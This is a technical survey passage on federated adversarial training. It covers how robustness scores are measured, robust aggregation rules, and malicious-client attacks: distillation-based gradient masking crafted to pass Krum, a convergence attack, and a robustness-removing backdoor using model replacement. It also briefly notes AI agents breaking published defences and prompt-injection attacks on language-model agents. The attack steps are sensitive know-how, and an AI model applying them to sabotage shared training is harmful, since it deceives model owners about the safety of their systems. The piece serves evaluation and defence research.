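# Attacks on federated adversarial training and the reliability of its robustness scores

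## Federated adversarial training and how its robustness is measured

In federated adversarial training, many participants jointly train one machine-learning model to resist deliberately altered inputs, without sharing their data. The method combines federated learning, which spreads training over the participants, with adversarial training, which trains the model on altered inputs so that it still answers correctly when given such inputs in use. McMahan and colleagues introduced the term "federated learning" in 2016. Most published experiments use image classifiers, and most direct work on attacking the combination dates from 2020 to 2023.

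The owner of such a model usually judges it by a robustness score, which is the share of test inputs that the model still gets right after a particular attack has altered them. Some participants may be dishonest, but the score is hard to interpret even when all of them are honest.

### One round of federated learning

The participants are called clients, and a central server coordinates them. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) describes two main settings. In the cross-device setting, the clients are phones or other small devices, as with Google's Gboard keyboard. A typical system draws on a million devices or more, picks 50 to 5,000 for each round, and needs 500 to 10,000 rounds. In the cross-silo setting, the clients are organisations such as hospitals or banks, and there are typically 2 to 100 of them.

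A round begins when the server sends the current model, a long list of numbers called parameters, to the chosen clients. Client $k$ trains that model for a while on its own $n_k$ examples and sends back the changed parameters $w_k$, or the difference from the old ones. The server then combines what it has received. The usual rule, federated averaging, weights each client by its amount of data:

$$w \leftarrow \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_k, \qquad n=\sum_k n_k .$$

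The server sends out the new model and the next round starts. The server never sees the raw data. This protects privacy, but it also prevents the server from inspecting what a client trained on and may leave it without test data resembling the clients' data.

### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that the model gets it wrong. The limit is called the perturbation budget, $\epsilon$. For colour photographs, researchers often set it at 8/255, which lets an attacker move each pixel value by at most 8 of its 255 steps, a change a person would hardly notice. Ordinary federated training offers no protection against such attacks. In *Delving into the Adversarial Robustness of Federated Learning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) tested a federated model on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small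 photographs in ten classes. It classified 85.81% of unaltered images correctly, but 0% under attack at about that budget.

The attack in that test was projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts at or near the original input $x_0$ and repeats one step:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{B(x_0,\epsilon)}\!\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(f(x^{t}),y)\right).$$

Here $L$ is the loss, which measures how wrong the model's output $f(x^t)$ is given the true label $y$. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction of pixel changes that raises the loss fastest. PGD keeps only the sign of the gradient for each pixel, moves the pixel by a small amount $\alpha$ in that direction, and then applies the projection $\Pi$, which pulls any pixel that has left the budget back to its edge. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older and weaker attack, takes a single step of size $\epsilon$.

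Adversarial training puts this attack inside the training loop. In the federated version the clients together try to solve

$$\min_{w}\;\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_k}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(w,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big],$$

where $D_k$ is client $k$'s data. The inner maximum looks for the worst permitted change $\delta$ to each example, and the outer minimum adjusts the parameters so that even this worst case does little harm. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so PGD stands in for it.

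Testing also uses PGD in place of the best possible attack. When PGD fails to fool the model on an image, another attack may still succeed. Robust accuracy measured by attack is therefore an upper bound on the model's accuracy against the best possible attacker. Only a certificate, a mathematical guarantee covering every change within the budget, gives a lower bound.

### The 2020 protocol and its results without attackers

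Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues (2020), in *FAT*, took what they describe as the first known steps in joining the two techniques. Their protocol alters only the client's part. In each batch of $N$ training examples the client turns $K$ into adversarial examples, leaves the other $N-K$ alone, and computes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K}\nabla_\theta L\big(x^{(i)}_{\text{adv}},y^{(i)};\theta\big)+\sum_{i=K+1}^{N}\nabla_\theta L\big(x^{(i)},y^{(i)};\theta\big),$$

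where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. The server averages the resulting updates as before. The fraction $K/N$ sets how much of the training effort goes into robustness.

Their first experiments were deliberately easy. They gave 51 clients equal shares of the data, had all of them take part in every round, and set $K/N$ to 0.5. They used MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) as well as CIFAR-10.

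| Dataset | Budget | PGD steps | Robust accuracy, central | Robust accuracy, federated | Clean accuracy, central | Clean accuracy, federated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 40 | 92.76% | 90.92% | 99.15% | 99.09% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.15 | 15 | 80.35% | 69.41% | 89.33% | 88.67% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 10 | 38.58% | 35.59% | 75.20% | 70.29% |

Zizzo and colleagues call the losses modest, which seems fair for two of the three datasets. On Fashion-MNIST, however, the model lost 11 points of robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy, the share of unaltered images it classifies correctly, fell by less than one point, so tracking clean accuracy alone would not have revealed the drop in robustness.

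FE-MNIST was harder to train on. It is a more realistic dataset of handwritten characters in 62 classes from 3,500 users, each with their own handwriting. With three clients per round, training failed to converge at the usual $K/N$ values of 0.5 and 1.0. Zizzo and colleagues got it to converge by setting $K/N$ to 0.1 for the first 200 rounds and 0.8 for the next 2,300. The resulting model reached 33.69% robust accuracy and 72.28% clean accuracy, against 37.21% and 82.11% for a centrally trained model. The researchers note that such careful tuning is often not feasible in a real federated system, where no one has direct access to all the data.

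### How much the score depends on the test

The FE-MNIST scores came from PGD with at most 40 steps. When Zizzo and colleagues retested with a stronger attack, using 100 steps and 40 random starting points per image, every FE-MNIST model, including the centrally trained one, lost 10 to 20 percentage points, even though no client had misbehaved. A model that had scored 33.69% would drop to roughly 14% to 24%. They had expected a smaller drop and did not know the cause.

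Later work also shows that robustness scores depend on the attack used, though how much varies widely. *FedProphet* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trained CIFAR-10 models over 100 clients and tested them with 20-step PGD and with AutoAttack, a standard battery of several attacks. Plain federated adversarial training scored 56.76% under PGD and only slightly less, 55.01%, under AutoAttack. A method in which clients train models of different sizes lost about a quarter of its score, falling from 24.88% to 18.72%. On Caltech-256, a harder set of larger photographs, another method fell from 3.14% to zero.

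The choice of attack can matter more than the number of steps. In *FedAPT*, Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2025) adapted CLIP, a large pre-trained model that links images to text, by training only a small set of added parameters across clients. On ImageNet, at a budget of just 1/255, their model scored 28.36% under 100-step PGD and 15.63% under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses a different kind of optimisation to find misclassifications. An earlier method that they adapted for comparison scored 15.85% and 2.73%. Part of the gap between attacks may reflect how Carlini–Wagner limits its changes, since they took its settings from a software library. But the PGD scores alone would make both models look far too robust. PGD can also fail even when the model isn't robust, because of gradient masking, in which the model's gradients are useless to the attack although adversarial examples still exist.

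On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, robust accuracy has risen from about 36% in 2020 to about 55%, though the comparison is rough because the later figure comes from a harder test and a different network. Researchers have moved on to larger pre-trained models, where the scores are harder to compare. Qi, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Lorica*, fine-tuned vision transformers (a newer type of image model) over 15 clients, giving each client its own final model, and reported an average of 57.52% under PGD on CIFAR-10. Some of the methods they compared against have higher accuracy under attack than without it, for instance 42.50% against 39.25%. A properly run attack should not raise accuracy, because the attacker can always leave the image unchanged, so the claimed margins over those methods deserve little weight. Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and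 Robust Defense in Federated Learning*, still name federated adversarial training as the state-of-the-art defence against adversarial examples, but object to the amount of computing it requires.

### Combining updates when some clients are malicious

All the results so far assume honest clients. A "Byzantine" client is one that may send any update. With plain averaging, one such client can ruin the model by sending an update large enough to outweigh everyone else's. Robust aggregation rules reduce the damage by discarding outliers or limiting their influence.

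Suppose seven clients each send one number. Six are honest and send 0.6, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.4, which average 1.03. The seventh sends 10. The number of clients is $n$, and $f$ is the number of malicious clients the server should withstand, so here $n=7$ and $f=1$.

| Rule | What the server does | Result | Condition | Most malicious clients out of 51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Averages everything | 2.31 | None may be malicious | 0 |
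| Median | Takes the middle value of each parameter | 1.10 | $n > 2f$ | 25 |
| Trimmed mean | For each parameter, averages the $n-2f$ values closest to the median | 1.12 | $n > 2f$ | 25 (Zizzo and colleagues used 24) |
| Krum | Picks the one update that lies closest to its neighbours | 1.10 | $n \ge 2f+3$ | 24 |
| Bulyan | Shortlists $n-2f$ updates with Krum, then applies a trimmed mean | 1.10 | $n \ge 4f+3$ | 12 |

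The median and the trimmed mean go back to Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*; the version of the trimmed mean in the table is the one that Zizzo and colleagues used. Krum comes from Blanchard and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*. It gives each update $V_i$ a score, the sum of squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours,

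$$s(i)=\sum_{i\to j}\|V_i-V_j\|^2,$$

and adopts the update with the lowest score as it stands. In the example each client has four such neighbours. The update 1.1 scores 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.15 and wins; the malicious 10 scores over 300. The Bulyan result in the table is for a simplified version that scores the updates once, where the full rule scores them again after each pick.

No aggregation rule can tolerate half or more of the clients being malicious. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (2022) gives a short proof. Suppose half the clients hold data for which the correct answer is −1, the other half hold data for which it is +1, and either half might be malicious. The server's answer would have to be close to −1 in case the first half is honest and close to +1 in case the second half is, which is impossible.

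The thresholds in the table are easy to over-read. Krum's guarantee has a second condition: the honest updates must lie close together compared with the size of the step they are trying to estimate. In the form given by *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021), the typical spread of the honest gradients, multiplied by

$$\kappa=\sqrt{2m+\frac{2f\,\big[(m-2)+f(m-1)\big]}{m-f-2}}\,,\qquad \text{where } m=n-f \text{ is the number of honest clients},$$

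must stay below the length of the true gradient. For 51 clients and 24 attackers $\kappa$ comes to about 177, so honest clients would have to agree to within roughly half a percent. For five attackers it is about 13. Krum may well work outside these limits, but then nothing guarantees it. The server must also choose $f$ in advance, without knowing how many clients are malicious. In one experiment, *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (2025) set $f$ to 5 for ten clients, which breaks Krum's own condition.

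How realistic such numbers are depends on the setting. Xiong and colleagues point out that defences commonly assume attackers control 10% to 25% of all clients, which for a keyboard app would mean over 10 million users. This objection is reasonable for phones but much weaker for a consortium of ten hospitals, where Krum tolerates three malicious members and Bulyan only one.

Robust aggregation can also lower robust accuracy when nobody attacks the training process. In the 2020 experiments on MNIST, robust accuracy was 90.92% with plain averaging, about 93% with the trimmed mean and Bulyan, and 81.82% with Krum. Some loss with Krum is unsurprising because it discards the updates of 50 clients in every round, but it caused no loss on Fashion-MNIST.

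### Why honest updates differ

A malicious client can avoid being trimmed by sending 1.3 instead of 10. The trimmed mean in the example then discards the honest values 0.6 and 1.4 and keeps the malicious one. The rules detect values far from the rest, so their usefulness depends on how closely the honest values cluster.

In practice, clients often hold different data. For example, one hospital may see mostly children, and one phone's owner may write in two languages. Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* that each client then minimises a somewhat different objective, so honest updates point in different directions. Adversarial training adds to this divergence. Zhai and colleagues give the example of 100 classes divided among ten clients. Each client can make adversarial examples only from its own ten classes, so it strengthens the model's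 boundaries around those but not around the other 90. If the server then discards that client as an outlier, the model may lose its protection for those ten classes.

Accuracy falls when data is split unequally between clients. Zhang and colleagues measured CIFAR-10 models trained with federated averaging and PGD-based training, and averaged robust accuracy over four attacks. Going from equal to unequal data lowered clean accuracy from 57.99% to 46.84% and robust accuracy from 31.95% to 26.79%. A more extreme split did more harm in *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2025). With ten clients holding two classes each, robust accuracy fell from 51.51% to about 25%, even though the attack was FGSM, a weak one-step method. They recovered the loss by having clients share 40% of the data, which gives up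 much of the reason for federating.

Robust aggregation also does worse when clients' data differ more. In tests with 200 clients on CIFAR-100, a 100-class relative of CIFAR-10, *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) found that every method did worse under the more unequal split. Under that split, the ordinary accuracy of the paper's own method fell from 32.12% with 10% malicious clients to 21.49% with 40%. A 2025 paper by Peng, Li, Vlaski and Ling, cited in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026), states in its title that the plain mean is more robust than robust rules when attackers falsify labels and clients' data differ.

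Clients also differ in computing power, and adversarial training needs a lot of it. Ten PGD steps add ten forward and backward passes through the network for each batch. Tang and colleagues calculated that training needs 302 megabytes of memory for their CIFAR-10 network and 1,130 for their Caltech-256 network, more than many small devices have available. Weaker clients can train a smaller model or only part of the large one, but their updates then vary more, and Tang and colleagues warn that this can stop training from converging. Weaker clients can also skip the adversarial part. In tests of one such scheme, where most clients lacked the resources for full adversarial training, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 84.81% and robust accuracy was 42.88%, about 14 points below what full adversarial training achieved. So when an update does little for robustness, the server cannot distinguish a hostile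 client from one that is short of memory.

The 2019 survey by Avent and colleagues listed much of this as open, including how adversarial training would perform on unequal data, how to choose a sensible perturbation budget without inspecting the training data, and whether small devices could handle the resource demands. The clearest progress has been on resource demands, where Tang and colleagues cut the memory requirement by 80% with almost no loss of robustness. Unequal data still lowers scores in every study above that varied it. Researchers mostly take a perturbation budget of 8/255 or 1/255 from earlier papers, which makes results comparable but gives little indication of what a real attacker would do.

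### What a malicious client can corrupt

Most research on federated adversarial training assumes that clients train honestly. Qi and colleagues say that malicious clients are rarely studied in this setting. In their own tests, 5% to 15% of clients were malicious. A malicious client can falsify three things.

An attacker can falsify its update by ignoring the training procedure and sending parameters of its choice. This gives it the most precise control, and Krum and the other aggregation rules are designed to defend against this kind of attack.

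A malicious client can falsify its training data by changing images or labels, then train exactly as instructed. *FedGuard* (2025) distinguishes this from forged updates because the local training process stays intact. Checking that the client ran the right program would therefore not detect the attack.

A malicious client can also falsify the robustness score. In the 2020 experiments, the clients privately held the test images as well as the training images, and the published robust accuracy is an average across clients. In Tang and colleagues' system, clients send their clean and robust accuracy to the server every round, and the server uses the ratio between the two to set the strength of the attacks used in training. A client that overstates its robust accuracy would push the server towards weaker attacks.

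## An attack that makes a weak model score as robust

Besides lowering a robustness score, a malicious client can make a weak model score as robust. In the 2020 experiments that introduced federated adversarial training, Zizzo and colleagues also had malicious clients replace the shared model with one that kept its score under PGD but had almost no resistance to a slightly modified attack. They did this using defensive distillation, a training technique that other researchers had proposed as a defense and that had failed four years earlier.

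### Defensive distillation

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

The temperature $T$ is normally 1. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even.

In defensive distillation, the defender first trains a "teacher" network at a high temperature, such as 100. The teacher relabels the training data with probabilities, so a handwritten digit might be labeled 80% a 7 and 20% a 1. The defender then trains a second network on these soft labels at the same temperature, and sets the temperature back to 1 when the network is used.

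Distillation seemed to work very well at first, reportedly cutting the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Two of its inventors, Papernot and McDaniel (2016), reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that it also stopped the one-step FGSM attack. In the same month, Carlini and Wagner (2016) showed in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* that a distilled network was no safer than an ordinary one.

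### Why the gradient vanishes

During training, the softmax divides every logit by 100, so the network learns to produce logits about 100 times larger to reach the same confidence. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of the logits added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. Once the temperature is back at 1, the softmax uses these larger logits at full size.

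Suppose an image has two possible classes, with a logit of 200 for the right one and 0 for the wrong one. The probability of the wrong class is about $e^{-200}$, or $1.4\times10^{-87}$. The smallest positive number that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can hold is about $10^{-45}$, so the computer stores zero. PGD needs the gradient of the loss, which for true class $y$ is

$$\nabla_x L=(p_y-1)\,\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\,\nabla_x z_i .$$

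When $p_y$ is stored as exactly 1 and the other probability as exactly 0, both terms are zero. PGD then takes the sign of zero, so it changes no pixels and finds no adversarial example.

Dividing the logits by 100 turns them into 2 and 0, which gives the wrong class a probability of 0.12 and restores the gradient. The gradient is small, but PGD only uses its sign. The division doesn't change which logit is largest, so the rescaled model gives the same answer as the original on every image. Any adversarial example that PGD finds on the rescaled model also works on the original.

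Carlini and Wagner's attack changed a few pixels by a large amount, whereas PGD changes many pixels slightly. Earlier attackers had used the gradients of the logits, which give equal weight to changes in very unlikely classes and likely ones. Carlini and Wagner switched to the softmax output, found that its gradients vanished, and divided the logits by $T$ to restore them. With one further change to how it selected pixels, the attack made the distilled network assign 96.4% of images to a class of the attacker's choice, altering 36 pixels on average. On an undistilled network it succeeded 86% of the time and altered 45 pixels on average. A month later, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) presented the attacks that now carry their names, which succeeded every time on both distilled and undistilled networks. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017)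 acknowledges that attackers can evade the original method, links this to gradient masking and proposes a revised version.

### Getting a distilled model past Krum

Krum selects a single client's update and applies it unchanged, so an attacker whose update is selected controls the model for that round. Zizzo and colleagues gave the attacker 24 of 51 clients, the most that Krum is supposed to withstand. Each malicious client started from the current global model, ran both stages of distillation on its own data at temperature 100, and sent the resulting weights to the server.

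Their first version failed because distillation changed all the weights, which moved the updates so far from the honest ones that Krum rejected them. They then retrained only the layer with the fewest weights and left the rest of the server's model unchanged. Krum sums squared differences over all parameters, so a change to one small layer contributes few terms to the sum. In the MNIST network that the group described the following year, the smallest layer is the first, with 272 of more than 800,000 parameters. A small layer can still affect every logit, because everything the network computes passes through it.

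Having many attackers also helps the attack. With 51 clients and 24 attackers, Krum scores each update by the sum of its squared distances to its 25 nearest neighbours, and selects the update with the lowest score. If all the attackers send the same update, each has 23 neighbours at distance zero and only two that add to its score, while all 25 neighbours add to an honest client's score. Krum can then select a malicious update that is about three and a half times as far from the honest updates as they are from each other.

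| | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Krum, no attack: robust accuracy under PGD | 81.82% | 70.02% |
| Krum, distillation attack: apparent robustness under PGD | 81.99% | 67.41% |
| Same model under a transfer attack | 12.64% | 33.74% |
| Same model under PGD with rescaled logits | 0.29% | 4.19% |
| Clean accuracy, no attack | 97.41% | 85.49% |
| Clean accuracy, distillation attack | 88.42% | 77.33% |

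On MNIST, the owner would have seen the same PGD score that Krum gives without any attacker, but the model resisted the rescaled attack on only 3 images in 1,000. A transfer attack, which makes adversarial examples on a different model and so needs no gradients from the target, did less damage than the rescaled attack but still enough to show that the MNIST model was weak. The attack on training took 15 rounds to take effect on MNIST and 100 on Fashion-MNIST, and the rescaled scores are averages over the period after that.

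The attack did lower clean accuracy, by nine points on MNIST and eight on Fashion-MNIST. On MNIST this should have raised suspicion, since even a modest network normally gets about 99% right. On a new task with no known benchmark, an owner could easily blame such a loss on adversarial training, Krum, or differences between clients' data, all of which can lower accuracy.

The attack also doesn't have to leave this trace. *Certified Federated Adversarial Training* (Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues, 2021) repeated it in rounds where most clients were malicious, which defeats median-based aggregation. On MNIST, the distilled model had slightly lower clean accuracy than an honestly trained one (97.23% against 98.78%) but scored higher under PGD (95.22% against 92.03%). On CIFAR-10, with a temperature of 25, the distilled model scored higher both on clean images (78.35% against 72.71%) and under PGD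 (44.17% against 40.24%). An owner choosing between the two CIFAR-10 models by these scores would have picked the compromised one, although robustness certificates did distinguish them.

### What happened to trimmed mean and Bulyan

The distillation attack failed against the trimmed mean and Bulyan. Zizzo and colleagues attribute this to averaging around the median, which removes the fine control over weights that the attack needs. With 24 attackers among 51 clients, the trimmed mean keeps only three values for each parameter, and these can come from different clients for different parameters. The median always lies within the range of the 27 honest values. The distilled weights work only as a set, but the server ends up with a mixture of values from different clients.

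This is a reason to prefer these rules to Krum, but not strong evidence that they prevent gradient masking. The group tested these rules against only one masking method, which it had adapted to Krum.

Zizzo and colleagues used a different attack against the trimmed mean and Bulyan, which Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg had published in 2019. It is meant to stop the model from converging. For each parameter, every attacker sends $\mu+k\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the honest updates. The attackers used $k=-1.5$ against the trimmed mean and $k=-1$ against Bulyan, which kept their values close enough to the mean for the rules to accept them.

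In the seven-client example from the previous section, the honest values have a mean of 1.03 and a standard deviation of 0.25, so the attacker sends 0.66 and the trimmed mean returns 0.97. This 6% error is small, but in the experiment nearly half the clients pushed in the same direction in every round.

| Dataset | Rule | Attackers | Robust accuracy, before → after | Clean accuracy, before → after |
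|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Trimmed mean | 24 | 92.82% → 46.20% | 99.03% → 93.98% |
| MNIST | Bulyan | 12 | 92.71% → 79.01% | 99.06% → 96.57% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Trimmed mean | 24 | 69.07% → 50.54% | 85.07% → 70.02% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Bulyan | 12 | 69.97% → 60.09% | 88.94% → 78.09% |

These scores are the best each model reached during training, so they overstate the trimmed mean's robustness. On MNIST its robust accuracy peaked at 46.20% and then dropped quickly. Zizzo and colleagues conclude that only Bulyan offered meaningful protection. But Bulyan faced only 12 attackers, its limit, so the table doesn't show which rule would do better against the same number of attackers.

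The convergence attack is the less deceptive of the two for the model's owner. It halved robust accuracy on MNIST while lowering clean accuracy by only five points, but an ordinary PGD test would have revealed the damage, whereas the same test overstated the distilled model's robustness.

### Would a better test have caught it?

For this attack, dividing the logits by 100 before running PGD takes one line of code, and the method had been public since 2016.

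The owner did have some reason to trust PGD, however. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined the nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed to resist an attacker with full access to the model but offered no mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on gradient masking, and the researchers broke six of those completely and one partially. Adversarial training with PGD did not rely on it and kept 47% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. An owner who has instructed every client to do adversarial training would therefore not expect masked gradients. The distillation attack exploits that expectation by substituting a model trained in another way.

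Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of masking. The distilled model should show several of them. Only the second entry below is based on a measurement, and the others follow from how PGD behaves when its gradient is zero.

| Warning sign | Distilled model under ordinary PGD |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack does better than a many-step attack | Unlikely, since both receive a zero gradient |
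| An attack without access to the model's gradients does better than one with access | Yes: a transfer attack left 12.64% on MNIST, PGD left 81.99% |
| An attack with no limit on its changes still fails on some images | Likely, since PGD doesn't move at any budget |
| Random search finds adversarial examples that PGD misses | Unclear |
| A larger budget doesn't raise the attack's success rate | Likely, for the same reason as with no limit |

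Athalye and colleagues warned that the list might not cover every case, but other researchers began to treat a model with none of the five signs as free of masking. The signs are useful for catching masking, but Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) showed in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that they cannot rule it out. Their counterexample is a defence that adds random noise inside the network and shows none of the signs. They trained it on 100 classes of ImageNet photographs with a budget of 4/255. One version raised robust accuracy under PGD from 50.94% to 60.60%. When they averaged the gradient over 25 random draws of the noise to reduce its effect on PGD, robust accuracy fell to 44.50%, lower than that of the network without the defence.

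### AutoAttack

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a more thorough option that was available before the federated experiments. It runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. The third looks for the smallest change that produces an error, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses random search without gradients.

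One of the PGD versions replaces the usual loss with one that the size of the logits cannot affect:

$$\mathrm{DLR}=\frac{b-a}{\ell_1-\ell_3},$$

where $a$ is the logit of the true class, $b$ is the highest logit among the other classes, and $\ell_1$ and $\ell_3$ are the largest and third-largest logits overall. With logits of 200, 0 and −100 the loss is −200/300, or −0.67, and dividing all three by 100 leaves it the same. The distillation attack relies on oversized logits, so AutoAttack would very probably have exposed it. Zizzo and colleagues cited AutoAttack but did not run it on their distilled models.

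Croce and Hein found the same problem in a published CIFAR-10 model that nobody had sabotaged. Under PGD with the usual loss, its robust accuracy was 79.67%, barely below its clean accuracy of 81.30%, because almost every entry of the gradient was zero. AutoAttack lowered it to 40.22%. The model's original paper had avoided this error and reported 43.17%, but many other papers had overestimated robustness. AutoAttack gave a lower score than the original paper for 48 of 49 models without random components, by more than 10 points for 13 of them and more than 30 for eight. Nearly all of the most robust models in the comparison were trained with some form of adversarial training.

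Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test, and later work supports treating it as only a minimum. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, studied a defence that gives each real class a "dummy" twin. Training steers adversarial examples into the twin, which the system then maps back to the correct class. AutoAttack is designed only to push an image out of its true class, so it tends to push it into the twin, where it does no harm. An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence. On CIFAR-10, the defence scored 58.61% under AutoAttack but 29.52% under an adaptive attack that pushed images away from both the true class and its twin.

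RobustBench, a widely used public ranking of robust models, still relies on AutoAttack. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, argue that AutoAttack doesn't show how close it has come to the worst case, so a high score may mean a strong defence or a weak attack. They built alternative sets of attacks and tested them on 13 defences across a range of budgets. Their attacks matched or beat AutoAttack on up to ten of the 13 when the budget limited the change to each pixel, as it does in this field. They also found that rankings at a single budget are unstable, since all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two places when the budget varied.

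### How often reported robustness fails

Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective, and name gradient masking and obfuscation as the most common reasons for wrong claims. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) lists three of the larger rounds of failures: ten detection methods in 2017, seven of the nine ICLR defences, and all 13 defences in a later study of work from 2018 to 2020. These counts don't give a failure rate for defences in general, because researchers often choose targets they expect to break. The ICLR study and the AutoAttack comparison are better guides because both covered a broad set of recent work. In both, many defences had seriously overstated scores.

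Adversarial training is the main exception. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* still describes it as robust in practice, though it notes that the method scales poorly to large models and reduces clean accuracy. This robustness applies only to models that were actually trained this way, and the owner of a federated model cannot assume that theirs was.

Breaking a defence used to require an expert, but AI agents can now break some. Carlini and colleagues gave language models the code of 51 published defence implementations and counted a success when robust accuracy fell below half of clean accuracy. The best agent in their March 2025 tests broke 11 of the 51. In the published version of *AutoAdvExBench*, several agents together broke 37%. Neither figure estimates how many of the defences are sound. In the March tests, the agents often failed before they could attack a defence,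 because they couldn't get old research code to run or make it differentiable. They also never found a fix when masked gradients pointed the wrong way. These are 2025 models, and newer ones would probably do better.

The same weakness appears outside image classification. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that adaptive testing found successful attacks against four of five defences that had seemed strong at protecting language-model agents from malicious instructions hidden in the material the agents read.

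### Testing a federated model

Not all of these failures carry over to federated learning. The dummy-class defence changes how the system translates its outputs, and the noise defence changes the network's structure. A malicious client normally can't do either, because the server fixes the structure and accepts only parameters. Such a client could use distillation, though, because the size of the logits depends only on the parameters. These experiments are solid evidence that AutoAttack can overstate robustness, but they don't show that a client could make it do so.

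Computation is a more immediate obstacle. Yu and colleagues report that AutoAttack takes 4,900 iterations, while Zizzo and colleagues used 40 PGD steps on MNIST, so few servers could run AutoAttack in every round. Testing only the finished model would take less computation, but by then a masked model might have been in place of the honest one for hundreds of rounds. Yu and colleagues describe a possible compromise, an earlier method called MIFPE that divides the logits by the gap between the two largest before computing the loss. Logits of 200 and 0 become 1 and 0, so the server can undo the effect of distillation without guessing the attacker's temperature. They report that MIFPE comes close to AutoAttack's results in 100 iterations, although it too failed against the dummy classes.

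## An attack that removes robustness and leaves ordinary accuracy intact

The distillation attack leaves a weak model that scores well under PGD. Adversarial Robustness Unhardening (ARU) is a more direct attack that removes the model's robustness, while the model still classifies unaltered images about as well as before. Kim, Li and colleagues named it in *Adversarial Robustness Unhardening via Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, a 2023 workshop paper they later extended. Running PGD on the attacked model would reveal the damage, so ARU deceives only an owner who relies on clean accuracy or an out-of-date robustness test.

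### The attackers' objective

The attackers want the shared model's parameters $\theta$ to solve

$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(h_\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[L(h_\theta,x,y)\big]\le H,$$

where $h_\theta$ is the model and $S$ is the set of changes that the perturbation budget allows. The first part is the objective of adversarial training with the outer minimum turned into a maximum, so the attackers want the loss on adversarial examples to be as high as possible. The condition keeps the loss on unaltered inputs below a limit $H$, so that clean accuracy stays high and nobody becomes suspicious. Without it, the attackers could simply wreck the model.

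Ordinary federated training produces a model with high clean accuracy and almost no robustness. Kim and colleagues trained one on CIFAR-10 that had 85.3% clean accuracy and 0.6% robust accuracy. The attackers need only such a model and a way to replace the shared model with it.

Kim and colleagues class ARU as a backdoor, a hidden weakness planted during training. The better-known kind of backdoor makes the model give a wrong answer whenever an image contains a particular pattern of pixels, so only people who know the pattern can exploit it. ARU leaves the model open to anyone who can run PGD on it, including every client, since each has a copy. This gives attackers more freedom, but the owner can also use PGD to find the weakness.

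### Extracting a non-robust model

Clients in federated adversarial training receive only robust models from the server, so the attackers first have to weaken one. A few colluding clients take the current shared model and train it among themselves for ten rounds. In the first five rounds of the CIFAR-10 experiment, they altered half of their images with PGD and labelled each altered image with the model's wrong prediction, so an altered cat that the model classified as a dog was labelled "dog". This trains the model to change its predictions when images are altered in this way, and it soon loses its robustness. In the last five rounds, the attackers used only unaltered images to limit the damage to clean accuracy.

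One to five attackers were enough to lower robust accuracy. Clean accuracy was also lower with small groups, because the model overfitted to their few images. The method worked less well on a two-class task, telling true news articles from false ones, where training on wrong labels can reduce a classifier to guessing. In that experiment the attackers trained a model from scratch, and three of the 20 clients had enough data to do this.

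### Replacing the shared model

To install their model, the attackers use model replacement, a technique that Bagdasaryan and colleagues described in 2020. With 40 equal clients, each upload counts for one fortieth of the average, so an attacker multiplies the change it wants by 40. If $G$ is the current shared model, $R$ the model the attacker wants and $\gamma$ the boost, here 40, the attacker uploads

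$$U = G+\gamma\,(R-G).$$

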